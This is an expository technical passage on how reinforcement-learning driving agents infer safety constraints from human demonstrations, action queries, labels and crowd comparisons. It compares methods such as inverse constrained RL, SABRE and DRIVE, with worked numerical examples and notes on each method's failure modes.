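Symplex, the system that learned about potholes, turned expert drives into readable rules. Most work on learning rules from demonstrations instead fits a numerical score, an approach called inverse constrained reinforcement learning. It assumes that the reward is known and that the demonstrators obey hidden rules. It also assumes that, within those rules, they are more likely to choose behaviour with a higher reward.

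The score φ(s,a) lies between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). This literature calls it "feasibility", but it concerns a single step, whereas a feasible state in the earlier sections is one from which the agent can keep the rules for ever. Here it is called the permission score. Under the model, a drive τ with total reward r(τ) has the probability

P(τ) = exp(r(τ)) × Πₜ φ(sₜ,aₜ) / Z(φ)

where Z(φ) is the sum of the numerator over all possible drives. Maximum likelihood picks the scores that make the N recorded drives most probable, which means maximising

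Σᵢ [ r(τᵢ) + Σₜ log φ(sₜ,aₜ) ] − N log Z(φ)

where i runs over the drives and t over the steps of each drive. Raising the score of a recorded step increases the first part. Lowering the score of a step that the demonstrators avoided reduces Z and so increases the second part. Nobody can list all possible drives to compute Z, so the computer estimates its effect from the drives of a trained policy:

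1. Start with scores near 1 everywhere and train a policy to maximise the reward.
2. Raise the scores of steps in the recorded drives and lower the scores of steps in the policy's own drives.
3. Retrain the policy with 1 − φ as its cost and a budget at or near zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the policy drives like the demonstrators.

If the policy and the demonstrators take the same step equally often, the two changes in step 2 cancel out. Liu and colleagues warn in their survey that such overlap can slow training and give safe states the wrong scores.

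The scores are not yet a binary cost, because a neural network's output usually stays strictly between 0 and 1. Small deviations also accumulate. If a harmless ten-minute drive scores 0.999 at each of its 600 steps, the product of the scores is only 0.55. Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the budget is typically slightly above zero for this reason. A designer who needs a binary label for an action mask can apply a cut-off, such as c = 1 when φ is below 0.5.

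### An untaken action is evidence only if it would have paid

In the first section, keeping the lane behind the lorry was worth 7.5 and moving left was worth 9.3. We now add a third option, driving at 30 km/h, which is worth 2.5, and treat all three values as certain. Suppose 20 recorded drivers face this choice and all keep their lane. The table shows how probable each driver's choice is under different rules.

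| Forbidden actions | Probability of keeping the lane |
|---|---|
| None | 14.2% |
| Crawling | 14.2% |
| Moving left | 99.3% |
| Moving left and crawling | 100% |

A rule against moving left makes each driver's choice seven times as probable. Over 20 drivers, these factors multiply to about 10¹⁷, which is overwhelming evidence for the rule. A rule against crawling hardly changes these probabilities, because drivers who want to get somewhere have no reason to crawl.

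Adding the second rule to the first still raises the probability a little, by about 14% over all 20 drivers. Maximum likelihood alone would therefore forbid both actions, and anything else that no demonstrator did. To prevent this, most methods penalize each extra restriction. The survey describes an algorithm by Scobee and Sastry (2020) that adds restrictions one at a time. At each step it chooses the restriction that removes the most predicted probability from behaviour that no demonstrator showed, so here it would first forbid moving left and could then stop.

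The score also depends on how often the model expects an action. Ignoring crawling, a permission score of φ for moving left gives

P(left) = 6.05φ / (1 + 6.05φ)

where 6.05 is exp(9.3 − 7.5). If one driver in 20 moves left, the best fit is φ = 0.009, so a single offender does not overturn the rule. But if half the drivers move left, the best fit is still only 0.17. With a cut-off of 0.5, the label is "forbidden" unless at least 75% of drivers take the action. A designer who uses this cut-off may outlaw something that most drivers do.

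### What demonstrations can't settle

Demonstrations often don't show which step of a high-reward plan is forbidden. For example, a car behind a lorry shortly before the car's exit could overtake only by cutting in front of the lorry. If experienced drivers stay behind, the rule may forbid moving left, or it may forbid cutting in afterwards. Both rules block the plan and fit the recordings equally well, but the first would also keep the car behind the lorry on a long empty stretch.

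Similarly, no good driver in the braking model holds speed when the distance is 7 and the speed is 4. The learned rule may forbid either hitting the obstacle or holding speed four seconds earlier. In the second case, the score already includes part of what the deletion algorithm would otherwise compute.

A wrong reward causes a different error. If the drivers' dislike of overtaking subtracts 7 points from their reward, 99.5% of them keep their lane without any rule. An algorithm that is given only the reward for speed will attribute this to a prohibition. These methods assume that the reward is known because different combinations of reward and rules can explain the same recordings, but for human drivers somebody has to guess the reward.

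The demonstrations also don't show whether people follow a prohibition or weigh a penalty. In an example by Liu and colleagues, the demonstrators take a detour that earns 9 instead of the shortest path, which earns 10. Either a prohibition on the shortest path or any penalty above 1 would explain this choice. The prohibition and the penalty lead to different behaviour only when the reward changes, as in the first section's example of a penalty for cutting in.

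With few demonstrations, the agent may also permit too much. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues therefore let the designer choose a confidence level, such as 90%, and look for a rule that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. In their lane-change illustration, the score is the share of people who would judge the manoeuvre safe. The method models this share with a Beta distribution and uses a low value from the distribution instead of its average.

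Suppose nine out of ten people judge a lane change safe. If every possible value for the true share of people who would judge it safe was equally likely beforehand, the average estimate of that share is 0.83, but we can be 90% confident only that it exceeds 0.69. With 90 out of 100 people, this lower bound rises to 0.85, so the rule can become looser as evidence accumulates. In the actual method, the counts come from a neural network that compares a drive with the demonstrations, rather than from a poll of drivers, so the 90% confidence depends on how accurate the network and the assumed reward are. The method can also show that there are too few demonstrations for a policy to reach a desired reward at the chosen confidence.

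### Social norms and chance events

In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (first published in 2023), Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues aim to learn social norms from demonstrations. They point out that demonstrators leave some states unvisited because norms forbid them and others because they offer little reward. Ordinary imitation does not distinguish between the two, which matters when an agent reaches a state the demonstrators never visited.

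Their method also corrects how the formula above handles chance. That formula assigns probabilities to whole drives according to their reward, as if drivers could choose how other traffic behaves. Suppose keeping the lane is worth 7.5, while moving left is worth 9.5 with probability 0.1 and 7 with probability 0.9. Moving left is slightly worse on average, at 7.25, but the formula treats the lucky outcome as a drive that drivers can choose, so it predicts that 89% of them will move left. If only 44% do, a rule seems to be holding the others back. A model that instead compares the average value of each action predicts 44%, so no rule is needed to explain the drivers' choices.

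Baert and colleagues train a policy to collect reward and keep its choices as varied as possible, provided that its average behaviour matches the demonstrations. They describe behaviour with a set of features, which could include the share of steps in which the car moves left into a short gap. If the agent's share is above the demonstrators', the weight on that feature rises, much like the multiplier in the first section. The weighted features serve as the cost. A neural network can supply the features if nobody knows in advance which ones matter.

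In a small grid where the agent sometimes slipped in a random direction, the method's violations increased only slightly as slipping became more common. Baert and colleagues also transferred a cost learned from a simulated four-legged robot to one with two disabled legs and to a simple moving point. Both committed fewer violations with this cost than with most of the other learned costs. Such transfer is useful for traffic rules, which apply to lorries as well as cars.

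The method assumes that demonstrators are nearly optimal. Baert and colleagues warn that if they are not, it may assign costs to harmless states that the demonstrators never visited. The method gives no guarantee far from the demonstrated paths, and the agent violates rules early in training, before it has learned them.

### A highway benchmark

To test whether a learned rule is right, researchers have to know the true one. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that nobody knows the exact rules human drivers follow. They therefore added their own rules to a simulator, trained agents to obey them, and used the agents' driving as demonstrations instead of human driving. The surrounding traffic comes from highD, the German motorway recordings from the previous section, which they divided into 3,041 scenarios.

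In one task, the ego vehicle must not exceed 40 m/s (144 km/h). In the other, it must stay at least 20 m from other cars. Each rule is a binary cost when the demonstrators are trained. The table shows how often policies trained with the learned rules broke the true ones in 100 test runs, and how much reward they collected before any violation.

| Method | Speed: violations | Speed: reward | Distance: violations | Distance: reward |
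|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier score added to the reward | 14% | −19.3 | 19% | −17.0 |
| Classifier with a multiplier | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
| Maximum likelihood | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |
| Maximum likelihood with a distribution over scores | 24% | −0.9 | 31% | 4.6 |

The first method trains a classifier to separate the demonstrators' steps from the agent's and penalizes the agent for steps unlike theirs. It has the fewest violations, but its car drives badly. The last method, which Liu and colleagues propose, comes closest to combining few violations with good driving. None of the four is good enough to use on a road. Each rule is also a single threshold that a designer could have written in one line.

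Baert and colleagues note that some of the benchmark's scenarios begin with the rule already broken, so some of these violations are unavoidable even for the demonstrators. They also consider the thresholds arbitrary. On the same two tasks, their training curves show their method ahead of the others by a large margin. But they measure the fraction of time steps in violation, so their figures aren't comparable with those in the table.

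Liu and colleagues also tested learning from demonstrators who break the rule. In a simulated robot task, the demonstrators took random actions until 20%, 50% or 80% of the recordings contained a violation. The learned policies committed more violations as this share rose. Ordinary maximum likelihood performed best, but it too did much worse at 80%. On a real motorway, where speeding is common, an agent that learns from every driver will probably learn a speed limit higher than the legal one.

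### Soft rules from recorded drivers

If demonstrators sometimes break a rule, the designer can instead look for a limit on the average cost. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) fixes a positive budget and learns a cost function to match. Fixing the budget doesn't limit which constraints can be learned, because doubling both the cost and the budget leaves the constraint unchanged. The method alternates between two steps. It first finds the most rewarding policy that stays within the budget under the current cost function. It then changes the cost function to maximize the cost of all the policies found so far, while keeping the demonstrators' average cost within the budget.

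Gaurav and colleagues prove that this procedure ends with a policy that behaves like the demonstrators, assuming finitely many policies, rewards that are never negative, and no other policy with exactly the demonstrators' return. They do not prove that the procedure finds the right rule. One step of the proof uses a cost proportional to the reward, which amounts to the rule "do not collect more reward than the demonstrators" and sets no limit on gaps or speeds. The practical algorithm simplifies the second step, so the guarantee does not cover it.

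In small test problems with a known rule, the learned cost was close to the true one. On one grid, its mean squared error was 0.04, compared with 0.21 and 0.25 for two earlier methods.

Gaurav and colleagues then used about 100 human drives from highD to learn how much distance drivers keep to the vehicle ahead. At 20 m/s, the required distance between the centres of the two cars was 60–80 m. At 40 m/s, it was 125–150 m with their method and 160–180 m with the other two. These distances equal time gaps of 3 to 4.5 seconds. The distance grows with speed, as it should, but the gaps are well above the two seconds described as ordinary in the section on lane-change rules, so the learned rule probably forbids a lot of harmless driving. Nobody can measure how much, because the drivers' true rule is unknown.

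A second experiment used lane changes from exiD, a set of recordings from German motorway junctions. The cost depends on the car's sideways speed and its distance from the centre of the target lane. Ten metres from the centre, the learned rule allows only movement towards the target lane at 1 m/s or more, while at 2.5 m it allows movement in either direction. Gaurav and colleagues call this rule reasonable. The two earlier methods did not find a usable rule.

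However, the learned rule describes how to complete a lane change, not when one is acceptable, because its inputs do not include other vehicles. A car that cuts in 5 m ahead of faster traffic gets the same label as one that moves into an empty lane if both steer the same way. To learn the courtesy rule described in the section on lane changes, the agent would need the distance and speed of the car behind as inputs.

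### DRIVE

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, report a violation rate of 0.0% for rules learned from human driving. Their system gives each transition a nonnegative cost φ(s,s′). Unlike a permission score, φ is high when the transition is unusual, and a transition is acceptable if φ is at most 0.05. A planner uses the learned rule as one constraint, alongside fixed limits on speed, acceleration and distance.

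Geng and colleagues trained the cost on recordings from an urban intersection and tested it without retraining on 1,047 motorway trajectories from highD. The learned rule had a violation rate of 0.00%, compared with 3.62% for the speed limit and 4.58% for the fixed collision rule, which they define as staying at least 10 m from the vehicle ahead.

The zero violation rate is measured against DRIVE's own rule, which may be lax. In the first set of urban tests, all four planners violated it 0.00% of the time, including a simple search method that broke other constraints more often. Nearly 5% of distance checks still failed, so the rule does not capture much of what careful drivers do.

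The printed training objective could produce such a rule, because it rewards low costs on recorded transitions and treats the normalising term, the counterpart of log Z above, as a constant. Assigning zero cost to every transition is then a perfect solution, even though it forbids nothing. The actual program may include a correction that the formula omits. In the first urban test, the planner that appears to be DRIVE has a violation rate of 1.81%, compared with 1.64% for constrained policy optimisation, an established learning method, although Geng and colleagues claim that DRIVE has the lowest average violation rate of all the methods.

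### Asking about single actions

The agent can also ask people about the rules instead of inferring them from what people do. Bennett and colleagues propose SABRE, an algorithm that never takes a forbidden action, even in training. Between episodes, the agent can ask an oracle, such as a cleaning robot's owner, a yes-or-no question about whether a particular action would be safe in a state it has visited. It doesn't have to take the action to ask about it.

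SABRE starts with a set of candidate rules and works as follows:

1. Discard every candidate that contradicts an answer received so far.
2. Treat an action as permitted only if all remaining candidates permit it.
3. Among the policies that are safe under this standard, train one to reach states where the candidates disagree about some action.
4. Ask about the disputed actions in those states, and return to step 1.
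5. After a set number of rounds, train a policy for the real reward, using only permitted actions.

Suppose the candidates all have the form "moving left needs a gap of at least x metres". The owner has judged 20 m unsafe and 60 m safe, so x lies between them. The agent stays in the right lane and, after a car appears 40 m behind it in the left lane, asks whether moving left would have been safe. If the owner says yes, every gap above 40 m is permitted. If suitable gaps keep occurring, six such questions reduce the width of the uncertain range from 40 m to about 0.6 m.

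The remaining uncertainty reduces the reward somewhat. Let H be the number of steps in an episode and U the highest probability with which any safe policy meets a disputed action during an episode. Bennett and colleagues prove that if each step earns between 0 and 1, treating disputed actions as forbidden loses at most H × U in total reward. For a 600-step drive and U = 1/10,000, the loss is at most 0.06. They also bound the number of episodes and the number of questions, which grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

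The guarantee is as strong as a zero budget can be, and it rests on four assumptions:

- The true rule is among the candidates.
- The agent knows one policy that always acts safely. For the cleaning robot, this can be standing still.
- A learning algorithm is available that finds a nearly optimal policy for any reward with high probability, and that follows only permitted policies while it learns.
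- The oracle's answers are always correct.

The first is the hardest to ensure. Suppose the true rule also depends on speed, but the candidate rules depend only on the gap. The owner approves a lane change at 30 m in front of a car that is barely faster. SABRE then permits every lane change at 30 m or more, including one in front of a car that approaches at 15 m/s, which breaks the courtesy rule. A richer set of candidates prevents this error, but those candidates will disagree about more states, so the agent has to ask more questions.

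SABRE's second assumption plays the same role as Kalweit and colleagues' assumption that driving straight is always safe. In the braking model, a car at (6, 4) crashes whatever it does, so no policy is safe there. An owner who judges only the present step would approve the action that leads to this state. SABRE therefore works only if the known safe policy is safe in every state the agent can reach, or if the owner considers later steps when answering.

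### Labels for segments

Chirra and colleagues learn the binary cost from an evaluator who labels whole segments of behavior, calling a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. This requires fewer answers than judging each moment separately. For a ten-minute drive, the evaluator gives 120 answers with five-second segments, compared with 600 when judging every second. They turn the task into ordinary classification with noisy labels for single states, and ask the evaluator only about segments that differ from earlier ones.

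The simplest version gives each step the label of its segment. A forbidden step then always carries the label "unsafe". A harmless step carries it only when something else in the segment went wrong. If each of the other steps is a violation with probability 5%, this happens to a harmless step in

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

of five-step segments, and in 62% of twenty-step segments. A classifier that goes with the majority gets harmless steps right for the short segments and wrong for the long ones. Its mistakes are mostly on the cautious side. With correct labels, a forbidden step never appears in a safe segment, so enough data should rule it out.

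Segments longer than one step did not work in Chirra and colleagues' driving tasks, which include changing lanes and overtaking (see the section on binary costs). If half of an untrained policy's steps are violations, 97% of five-step segments are unsafe, leaving too few safe ones to learn from. One remedy would be to start with short segments and lengthen them as the policy improves.

Harmless steps can also be labeled unsafe because they occur alongside violations. If the agent uses its indicator only before it cuts in, every segment with the indicator on is unsafe, and the classifier learns that indicating is forbidden. More data from the same policy doesn't help. The agent also has to indicate before some acceptable lane changes, and an evaluator has to label them.

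### Labels for whole drives

Low and colleagues ask for a single label per drive. An accepted drive clears all 600 of its steps at once. A rejected one shows only that something was wrong somewhere. To assign blame, a computer can model the probability of acceptance as a product of step scores,

P(accepted) = φ₁ × φ₂ × … × φ₆₀₀

and fit the scores to the labels. Suppose people accept a hundred drives with ordinary lane-keeping and reject a similar drive that also contains one cut-in. The accepted drives push the scores for lane-keeping towards 1, so the cut-in has to explain the rejection. If the rejected drive contains both a cut-in and a spell of tailgating, and no other drive contains either, the labels can't separate them.

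The running summary in Low and colleagues' method suits rules such as "at most two lane changes in ten seconds". The first two changes appear in many accepted drives, so their scores stay high, while a third within ten seconds gets a low score. A score based only on the current traffic would have to spread the penalty over all three changes.

People may reject a drive because small faults add up. A passenger might tolerate hard braking once but complain after the fifth time. No single step is then forbidden, so a label of 0 or 1 per step describes the problem wrongly. The learned contributions of the steps behave more like a graded cost with a budget for the whole drive.

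### Rules shared by a crowd

The cost can also be learned from comparisons, in which someone watches two drives and picks the better one without saying why. A passenger who always prefers the drive without a cut-in may be following a rule or may just like calm driving. Lin and Brown use the fact that people in a crowd have different tastes but may share the same safety rules.

Suppose ten passengers compare a fast drive that includes a cut-in with a slow, clean one. Half are in a hurry and usually pick the faster drive. If all ten pick the clean one, differences in taste are a poor explanation. If each passenger were equally likely to pick either drive, all ten would pick the clean one only about 0.1% of the time. The preference they share is then a candidate for the rule, and their remaining differences belong in each person's reward.

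Distinguishing rules from common preferences requires people whose tastes differ. If everyone in the sample dislikes strong acceleration, the algorithm will infer a rule against it, although the dislike is only a common preference. It can also miss a rule that protects people who were not asked, for example when passengers all enjoy an overtaking manoeuvre that frightens a cyclist. If none of the compared drives contains a cut-in, the comparisons provide no information about cutting in, however many people take part.

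Lin and Brown's guarantee for large penalties does not correct such errors, because it takes the set of forbidden pairs as given.

### Comparing the routes

The table sets out what each route asks of people and how it goes wrong.

| People supply | Harmless actions become forbidden when | Harmful actions become permitted when | What remains certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | drivers avoid a profitable action for another reason | the demonstrators break the rule, or keeping it costs them nothing | In theory, behaviour that matches the demonstrators' |
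| Answers about single actions (SABRE) | the candidates still disagree | the true rule is not among the candidates | No violation, even in training, if all four assumptions hold |
| Labels for segments | they often occur next to violations | the evaluator overlooks a violation | A safe segment clears its steps, if the label is correct |
| Labels for whole drives | they occur in the same rejected drives as a violation | the blame falls on another step | An accepted drive clears its steps, if the label is correct |
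| Comparisons by a crowd | everyone shares a taste | the people affected are not in the crowd | Clean drives rank first, if the learned rule is correct |

Demonstrations need the least extra work because recordings of traffic already exist, but they are the weakest basis for rules about rare dangers. If a driver never encounters a car approaching at 15 m/s in the next lane, their recordings don't show what to do. An evaluator can judge such a situation safely in a simulator.

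Only SABRE guarantees safety during learning, and only under assumptions that a designer can't fully check on a motorway. With a neural network that has millions of parameters, it is also hard to determine whether all the candidate cost functions that fit the human labels agree. The other methods can still adopt SABRE's principle that an action should count as forbidden until there is enough evidence to permit it.

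When the learned labels are used in an action mask, wrongly forbidden actions are also harder to notice than wrongly permitted ones. An agent that is allowed to make a harmful lane change will eventually make it, and someone may report it. If the mask forbids a harmless lane change, the agent never makes it, so the error goes unnoticed and the car is slower than it could be. People should therefore review forbidden actions as well as violations, for example by judging a random sample of the lane changes that the mask removed.

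The permitted actions need a larger sample, because wrongly permitting an action can cause harm. By the 3/q rule from the section on learning from experience, people would have to judge about 300 randomly chosen permitted lane changes and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. A car that changes lanes 20 times a day could still make a forbidden lane change about every five days.
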